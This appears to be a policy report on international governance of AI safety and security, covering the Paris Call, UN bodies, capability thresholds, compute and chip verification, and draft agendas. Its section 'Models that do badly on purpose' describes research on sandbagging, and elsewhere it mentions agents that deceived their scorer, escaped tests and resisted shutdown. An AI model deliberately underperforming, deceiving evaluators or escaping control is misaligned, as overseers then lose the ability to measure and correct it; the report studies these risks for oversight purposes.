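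On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and developers will build ways to interrupt their systems. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six governments and ten companies at the launch, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

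The text is not binding. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but said it would never work without follow-up by regulators. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept its principles before gaining access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would give the text some force even against companies that had not signed. By then, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

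On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, the risk-management framework he had proposed in September (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). If governments met his deadline, the framework would be ready about a year after the campaigners had wanted enforceable red lines.

### A threshold written out

A usable threshold must specify the test, who runs it, the score that counts as crossing, and what happens when a model reaches that score. Suppose states want a rule on unaided intrusion and agree that a model crosses the threshold if it takes control of a defended test network, without human help, at least once in thirty attempts. The table gives the remaining terms of this hypothetical rule.

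| Part of the rule | Example | Problem if states leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A copy of a medium-sized company's network, with current security updates and active defenders; three days for each attempt | A developer can choose a network that no model could enter |
| Conditions | Safety filters off; the tester may retrain the model and add tools | The result describes the filters or a poor set-up, and says little about the model |
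| Tester | A national institute, with an institute from another country repeating some attempts | Developers mark their own work, or governments protect their own companies |
| Score | Control of the main server in at least one of thirty attempts | One government calls three successes in ten a pass, and another calls it a failure |
| Consequence | The developer tells its government within three days and delays release until the tester finds that the safeguards work | Crossing the threshold produces a headline and nothing else |

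A test with too few attempts can miss a capability that a model shows only some of the time. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten attempts in a row, but only about a 4 per cent chance of failing thirty. A one-in-ten success rate is worth detecting because an attacker can try again. But thirty attempts of three days each would occupy a team of human defenders for ninety days, so testers would probably have to automate much of the defence. AISI's published simulations, with ten attempts and no active defenders, were much cheaper to run.

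Self-replication is harder to put into a rule. AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, divides it into obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new machines and keeping them running there. A model that can do only three of these cannot replicate by itself, but a criminal could help it with the fourth. Developers also start thousands of copies of an agent for ordinary work, so the rule would need to specify who can authorise copies and how many.

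States would probably argue most about what should happen when a system crosses the threshold. The twenty countries proposed only that governments meet, but even then every rival would learn which company had crossed it, and a government that feared falling behind might be tempted to sabotage the project. A halt would be a stronger response. The red-lines campaign quotes a passage in OpenAI's safety framework that requires a halt at the critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra at its critical level for cybersecurity and released a restricted version. A treaty that let developers judge whether their own safeguards were adequate would probably lead to the same outcome.

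### Models that do badly on purpose

A developer may want its model to score low on a capability test so that it can avoid restrictions. It could give the tester poor tools, or train the model to fail at the skill being tested. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide specific abilities unless the user supplied a password. They also found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on tests of harmless knowledge.

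A model may also underperform without anyone telling it to. In the 2024 experiments by Apollo Research, some models gave more wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that their developers would remove the skill if they scored high. A capability threshold would create a similar situation, because a high score would lead to restrictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to deceive their scorer.

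Testers can uncover some hidden abilities by retraining the model. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and his colleagues found that retraining on a few good demonstrations often recovered an ability they had locked behind a password. This is encouraging, but they had hidden the ability themselves by a known method, and a model that had learned to underperform in some other way might be harder to unlock. Retraining also requires deep access to the model, which companies may refuse to give a foreign institute.

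IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. For a frontier model, only the tests are practical at present. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give evidence that experts would universally accept. A high score on a test for a dangerous capability is therefore much better evidence that a model has the capability than a low score is that it lacks it. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, it has the ability to do so, but a model that fails thirty times may be incapable,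 may lack the right tools or may be deliberately underperforming.

### Tests that go out of date

A fixed test becomes easier over time. People publish solutions, which end up in the next model's training data. Models also improve until the test no longer distinguishes between them, as happened with AISI's longest cyber tasks. Real networks also change as defenders adopt new tools, so a model that could break into a typical company in 2026 might fail against the same company two years later.

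States could therefore define the ability in the agreement and let a technical group replace the test every year. The group would have to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, or it might move the threshold without noticing.

Updates can also become political disputes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists. An AI agreement would be less vulnerable to this if the technical group's new test took effect unless a majority of members objected. Governments might resist giving engineers that much power, since a harder test would free some companies from restrictions and an easier one would restrict more of them.

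### Weapon software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors usually count or measure objects. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. Under START I, a later US-Soviet treaty, inspectors permanently monitored certain facilities and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item.

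Inspectors cannot verify compliance when it depends on a drone's software. Two drones may be physically identical even if only one is programmed to wait for a person to approve each attack. An army could install software that attacks without approval on a thousand drones overnight and remove it before inspectors arrived. Inspectors can check some of the hardware, such as whether a weapon has a radio link through which a person could call off an attack, but they cannot tell from the link whether anyone will use it.

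Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would give an outside body only a hash of the record, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arose, the state could open the record and prove it was the original. This would protect military secrets in the meantime, but it would not reveal an attack that the army never recorded, or an operator who approved every target without looking. Like much of the law of war, a rule on how armies use weapons would probably depend on investigations after something had gone wrong.

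### The size of a training run

Training a frontier model is much easier to detect, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Fujimoto and Benz contrast nuclear weapons, which require large infrastructure, with AI, which they describe as digital and advancing in small laboratories and computing clusters. That description is only partly right for the largest models.

The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in training. California's law on frontier developers applies above 10²⁶, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. The number of chips needed is

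*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*),

where *C* is the total number of operations, *r* the useful operations each chip performs per second and *t* the training time in seconds. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Since 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 33,000 American homes.

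A building that uses this much power is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company. But the developer can spread the work over several sites, take longer, or wait for better training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold improvement per year, and their range of uncertainty extended to more than fivefold. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, the same ability needs 9 to 36 times less computing after two years.

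| Training run | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, over 100 days | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Today, over a year | 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| Same ability in two years, threefold annual improvement, 100 days | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Same ability in two years, sixfold annual improvement, 100 days | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 MW |

The last run would need only a small part of an ordinary data centre, and newer chips would reduce the number further. States could lower the legal threshold each year, but the rule would then cover more and more companies, many of them with harmless models. A developer can also reduce the computing needed for training by copying a stronger model's answers, or improve results by giving a model more computing time when people use it.

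A computing threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, but a useful way to decide which models must be tested. Before training begins, a company knows roughly how many operations it will use, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. States could require every developer above a certain amount of computing to submit its model for a capability test, and use the results to decide what happens next. Models trained with less computing would escape this requirement, so testers would also need the power to examine any that did unexpectedly well in public.

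### Checking what the chips did

Many proposals treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because both are physical, expensive and difficult to make. Hatz describes one called "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join. Critics object that such clubs could widen the gap between countries with advanced technology and those without it, a complaint many governments also make about the nuclear regime.

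An inspector who knows where the chips are may still not know what they are doing, because from outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched it.

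Sampling works well when a secret run is large. If a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 100 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 29,000, provided each chip's record is honest. If better methods reduce the run to 800 chips, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and inspectors would have to check around 3,700 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. A country could also use chips it had never declared, which sampling the declared ones would miss. To find those, inspectors would need reliable records of sales from the factories onwards, but these records would not include chips already sold or smuggled.

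The more detailed *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one method might still fail to defeat the others. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Their study also covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, which may leave out the 800-chip run.

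Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model a company releases is the one they tested. They could compare fingerprints of the weights, but companies update their models often, sometimes under the same name. An agreement would have to specify how large a change requires a new test. Inspectors would never see most modified copies of downloadable models.

Concerns about secrecy may hinder verification as much as technical limits do. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' confidential information. AI companies would have similar concerns about inspectors examining their chips and training records. Low trust between the United States and China adds to the problem. Hatz cites a study of American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found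 that sharing more complex safety technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. These aim for openness and cooperation without requiring states to accept limits. Two governments could, for instance, describe how they test military models without revealing the results. Such measures would be easier to agree on than inspections and might help each side learn what it could eventually verify, but a government could still describe an excellent testing programme and not follow it.

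People inside a programme have sometimes revealed what inspectors missed. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, before international inspectors investigated it. A secret training run would also need engineers, some of whom might object to it. Governments that signed the Paris Call intend to set up secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, but an engineer would take a far greater risk in a country that treats such a report as treason than in Paris or Ottawa.

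## What each agenda would contain and which body could take it

Meetings on AI and security have produced few questions that a body could decide. Each item in the two draft agendas below, one for systems in use and one for AGI, includes such a question and a first result that governments might reach within about two years. Items marked "both" appear on both agendas, though AGI changes what a body would have to decide about them.

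### Systems in use

| Item | Question to be decided | Body | Evidence it would need | First achievable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | May a weapon select people as targets, and does approving a mission count as control over each attack? | CCW expert group | Trials of how well commanders can foresee what a weapon will hit | Agreed limits on target types, area and duration, even if voluntary |
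| Targeting software | Must an army know what share of the software's flags are correct before it acts on them? | REAIM summit; NATO for its allies | Error rates from the places where armies use the software | A common way to measure accuracy, with secret results |
| Nuclear command (both) | Does human control extend to warnings and advice, or only to the launch decision? | Nuclear-armed states | Exercises with false alarms and short deadlines | More nuclear powers make the promise that Xi and Biden made in Lima |
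| Agent incidents (both) | Which incidents must a government report, to whom and how soon? | US-China channel, then a wider group | Developers' records of past incidents | A short standard notice and a contact office in each capital |
| Cyber and biological misuse (both) | Which test result obliges a developer to restrict a model? | National testing institutes, then the Security Council | Tests that a second institute has repeated; trials with people | Two countries test the same model and compare results |
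| Access (both) | What help do states without frontier developers get to protect their networks? | The UN's permanent cyber forum | Surveys of poorly defended hospitals and agencies | Early warning of software flaws |

Targeting software is the only item here without an obvious body to handle it. The UN's closest candidate is a three-day "informal exchange" on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. It could not adopt rules. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly asked only for a factual summary for the First Committee. The next REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, may be a better place to agree on a method of measurement, because armies send their own experts and no state can block the others.

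### AGI

| Item | Question to be decided | Body | Evidence it would need | First achievable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command (both) | How can a leader reject advice from a system that knows more than any adviser? | Nuclear-armed states | Tests of whether officers notice bad advice from such a system | A promise to keep staff who can assess a warning without AI |
| Agent incidents (both) | Must a government report that a developer cannot stop or correct a system, even before it does harm? | US-China channel, then a wider group | Shutdown drills on the most capable models | The standard notice covers failed shutdowns |
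| Cyber and biological misuse (both) | What follows when a model can design weapons that no expert could? | National testing institutes, then the Security Council | Tests for new weapons as well as known ones | A shared description of the ability |
| Access (both) | How would states without AGI share in its benefits and in decisions about it? | General Assembly | Figures on who controls the best models and chips | Agreed wording in 2027 |
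| Automated AI research | When must a developer report that AI is improving AI without people checking the steps? | National governments, then the US-China dialogue | An independent measure of the work AI does alone | Developers report one common measure |
| Attacks on AI projects | Will states promise not to attack each other's data centres? | United States and China | Locations of the largest data centres | An exchange of lists |
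| Large training runs | Above what amount of computing must a developer declare a run? | States with frontier developers | Records of chip sales and electricity use | Voluntary notice before the largest runs |

None of these questions requires delegates to agree on whether AGI exists. Four of the seven items are also on the first draft, so a body could start on them while its members still disagree about priorities. The other three concern the few states that have frontier developers, and a meeting of all 193 UN members would probably add little to them at first. People who expect AGI soon could fairly object that they care most about those three.

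### What the Security Council can decide

A binding Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member. Putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural decision, which also needs nine votes but which no member can veto. In January 2022, for example, Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops on Ukraine's border and lost by ten votes to two, with three abstentions. The United States therefore could not keep AI off the agenda by itself.

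Nine members of the Security Council could perhaps set up the working group on AI that Zeng proposed in 2023, even if a permanent member objected. The UN Charter lists the creation of subsidiary bodies among the Council's procedural powers, and procedural decisions can't be vetoed. In 1959 the Council used this power to send a subcommittee to Laos over the Soviet Union's objection. A permanent member can insist that a question is substantive, and in the Council's early decades it could then veto the decision on whether the question was procedural, but this "double veto" has fallen out of use. The working group would achieve little if the two countries with the most advanced developers refused to attend.

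The Council can also deal with AI under subjects it already handles. On 11 September 2026 it met to review 25 years of counter-terrorism, and briefers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks, partly over the wording on new technology. If a passage on terrorists' technology is that hard to agree on, a text on frontier AI will be harder. The Stimson Center attributes the cautious wording of the four-country statement of December 2025 to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

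### What the other bodies can decide

The CCW's consensus rule gives every party a near-veto over both procedure and substance. Russian objections forced the November conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Even a protocol that everyone accepted would bind only the states that ratified it. One advantage of the convention is that it regulates weapons, so a CCW rule would not need to define AI. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. However, the CCW could not take up a model that is not part of a weapon.

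The General Assembly votes by majority, or by two-thirds for recommendations on peace and security. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons have easily met both thresholds, but AI texts do not always get that much support. The draft on non-military AI that the Assembly's economic committee approved in November was a Russian text opposing the monopolisation of AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). It won 58 per cent of the votes cast, which was enough for a text on development but less than a recommendation on peace and security would need.

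The General Assembly cannot bind states, but it can adopt a treaty that has been blocked in a body that works by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required everyone's agreement. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the CCW fails to agree on one in 2028. A treaty adopted this way would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia has never joined the Arms Trade Treaty.

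NATO's members also decide by consensus, but they have fewer disagreements and can turn a principle into a technical standard for their forces. In 2021 they adopted six principles for military AI. These include reliability, and explainability and traceability, which the United States and others later removed from the CCW text. NATO's operational command bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so the alliance has a reason to decide how to measure the software's accuracy. NATO's rules would not apply to Russia, China or Israel, and an adversary might see a common standard as preparation for war. Allies could reduce that suspicion by publishing how they measure accuracy and keeping the results secret.

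Two governments can move faster than any of these bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the US-China incident channel came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But two governments can leave out the country that suffers most. If an American AI agent entered another Australian database, nothing the United States and China have published would entitle Australia to a warning. They could easily fix this by promising to pass on any notice that concerns a third country.

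### A gap between the civilian and military mandates

The UN General Assembly handles civilian and military AI in separate processes. Its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain". Its first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

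Negotiators tightened the first of these limits, the restriction to non-military AI, in stages. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel and the Dialogue. The next draft said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. In the draft of 17 July 2025, the limit covered the activities of both bodies, and the Assembly kept that wording. At least some governments seem to have wanted to prevent the new bodies from moving into military questions later.

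Most frontier models do not fit this division, because civilian companies build them and both civilians and armed forces may use them. Three cases show where the two mandates are unclear.

An army may buy a general-purpose model and build it into targeting software, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The 2024 resolution covers the "whole life cycle" of AI applied in the military domain, from before the design stage to procurement and retirement. Read literally, that includes the model's training, which a civilian company carried out for mostly civilian customers. The UN panel can also study that training, as long as it leaves out the military use. Two UN processes could therefore examine the same training run, but neither could examine everything from the company's work on the model to its use in an air strike.

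In the second case, an agent escapes from a company's test and enters another country's health database. No army is involved, so the panel can study the event, as it studied the attack on Hugging Face in its September brief on AI agents. The Dialogue can discuss it too, because its themes include safe AI and human oversight, but neither body can do more than study or discuss it.

The hardest case is an escaped agent that enters an air-defence network. Nobody gave it a military purpose, but its effects are military. The military-AI resolution excludes it if coverage depends on the model's origin. A government could argue that the panel's mandate also excludes it, because the target is military. The panel's supporters would have a good answer, since the exclusion refers to AI "for military purposes" and appears in the preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no obligations. But the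 panel's experts need the Assembly to renew their mandate, so they may prefer to avoid the argument.

Such a case fits best with the Security Council, because the Council's jurisdiction depends on a threat to peace and not on who built or owns a system. The Council is poorly suited to routine work, which the First Committee could take up by creating a separate item on the effects of civilian AI on international security. The committee already handles cybersecurity, so its remit is not limited to armies. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, already treats the effects of civilian AI on peace and security as a separate subject in its 2026 yearbook. A majority could add the item without amending either existing resolution.

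The UN's permanent cyber forum, the Global Mechanism, could handle part of it. Its chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. But PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October Russia proposed a rival resolution favouring a binding cyber treaty based on national sovereignty, and that Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside.

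### What the Global Dialogue did in 2026

The first Global Dialogue brought more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Organisers had consulted governments, companies, academics and campaigners for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Because governments do the voting, this difference matters for any security agenda.

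At the meeting, the scientific panel presented a report completed in three months. The Dialogue closed with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance, in the words of Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Dialogue was not meant to produce more than this in its first year. The Assembly gave it at most two days a year and asked its co-chairs for a summary, which governments do not negotiate.

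Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two other lawyers read the participants' statements for EJIL: Talk! and found little shared understanding. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Many speakers wanted some coordination of rules, but the statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. The lawyers thought access to the technology was the only theme that might lead to commitments.

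The meeting in New York in May 2027 should matter more. Its co-chairs have to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when states may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. At that session, states could also revise the words "non-military domain", keeping the bar on weapons but adding a sentence that allows the panel to study how civilian systems affect international security.

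Agreement will still be hard. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, was asked how the UN could give developing countries real power over AI's rules. She said that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

### What fits the American position

The United States objects to global rules and new global structures, but Kratsios did not rule out sharing good practice. PressAfrik reports that in October the American delegation told the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". Since the US government now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, the objection presumably covers today's targeting software as well as future AGI.

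Agent incidents fit this position best, because the United States has already agreed to discuss them with China. Misuse may fit too. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent also named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic for the talks. Exchanging testing methods would count as sharing good practice. Promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would be a small concession for Washington, since a previous administration has already made that promise to China.

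| Compatibility with the American position | Items |
|---|---|
| Fits now | Agent incidents between governments; comparing tests for misuse; human control of the launch decision; NATO standards for targeting software |
| Fits if voluntary or bilateral | Autonomous weapons; a promise not to attack data centres; notice of large training runs; a common measure of automated research |
| Does not fit | Binding weapons rules; duties to a global agency; an international right of access to frontier models |

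Whether the United States would accept the middle row depends more on the form of the agreement than on its subject. It accepted a voluntary CCW text in September but opposed negotiations on a binding one. It might accept a common measure of automated research if American companies reported it to Washington, for example under the White House accord that six of them signed. It would almost certainly refuse if the companies had to report to an office in Geneva.

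China can support the first row for different reasons. Its foreign ministry called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the UN should have a central role, Yeni Şafak reports. Beijing can therefore present the channel as a step towards the UN while Washington presents it as an alternative to it. This ambiguity should help the channel survive for a while, but the two governments will have to address their disagreement if other countries ask to join.

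### A new agency or the existing ones

Guterres took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an agency, and twenty countries proposed an institution in September. Either could offer things that no existing UN body has, such as its own engineers, regular access to developers and the authority to call states together.

The IAEA's history suggests that an international AI agency could take many years to begin full inspections. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it opened in July 1957, which is quick for an international organisation, but comprehensive inspections began only in the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency now costs more than €400 million a year. An AI agency founded in 2027 might have little to inspect in its first years, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check what a foreign data centre is training, whereas IAEA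 inspectors could count uranium from the beginning.

Existing bodies could do some of this work sooner. National testing institutes have cooperated in an international network since November 2024. Its founders include Kenya and the United States but not China. At the UN, the disarmament research institute UNIDIR has launched a centre on AI, peace and security with a forum for states, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*. The centre can study civilian and military systems together, which the panel cannot, but it has no power to make rules. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes the June exchanges as a possible start to a single permanent forum on military AI. It says this would be difficult because many separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

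Diplomats find it easier to create discussion forums than bodies with the power to make decisions. In July the UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than forty members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. According to Stokel-Walker, its task is to widen access and build trust, and it has no power to regulate. A new agency without inspectors or access to models would mostly be another discussion forum, with more meetings for small missions to attend.

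A middle course could follow the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but states set up a preparatory commission, which built a network of some 300 monitoring stations and laboratories that has detected every North Korean nuclear test. Governments could similarly pay for a small technical office that keeps incident records in confidence and repeats other institutes' tests, and decide later whether to turn it into an agency. The office would probably have to begin without the United States, but American companies might use it voluntarily if their customers abroad asked for its results.

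### Does starting small help?

The sponsors of the Assembly's military-AI resolution propose a "step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, so that states still working out their national policies can keep up. Supporters of early narrow agreements hope that small successes will build the trust needed for an agreement on AGI. Opponents worry that narrow agreements will use up the time available to reach one.

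Waiting for a narrow agreement before starting on AGI saves time overall only if

*s* × *T*₂ > *T*₁,

where *T*₁ is the time the narrow agreement takes, *T*₂ the time the AGI negotiation would take without it, and *s* the share of *T*₂ that the earlier success saves. Suppose an AGI treaty would take ten years. A standard incident notice that takes six months to agree is worth waiting for if it shortens the later talks by more than 5 per cent. An agreement that takes two years has to save more than 20 per cent. Talks on autonomous weapons will have lasted fourteen years by 2028, so no amount of trust from them could have repaid the delay if everything else had waited.

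States don't have to work in sequence, though. Except in small missions, the CCW's weapons experts are mostly different people from the officials who would run an incident channel, so the two groups can work at the same time. The order of work also matters more for building skill than for building trust. Officials who have agreed on a test for hacking, and on what a notice must contain, will have methods they can reuse for more capable systems. They would learn much less about AGI from negotiating a rule on where an autonomous weapon may operate, however valuable that rule is in a war.

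The nuclear record partly supports both sides. Two months after the 1963 hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three, and fear may explain this progress better than trust. The test ban also removed the radioactive fallout that had driven much of the public protest. States conducted more tests after 1963 than before, and took 33 years to agree on a complete ban.

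An incident channel could have the same effect. If Washington and Beijing can say that they have dealt with runaway agents, they will face less pressure to accept outside tests or slow down a dangerous project. A general promise of further talks is weak protection against this, since the 1963 treaty had one in its preamble. A commitment tied to a date or an event would be harder to ignore. For example, the two governments could agree to meet within thirty days whenever a developer reports that it could not shut a system down, and to review each year whether the channel should cover more kinds of incident.
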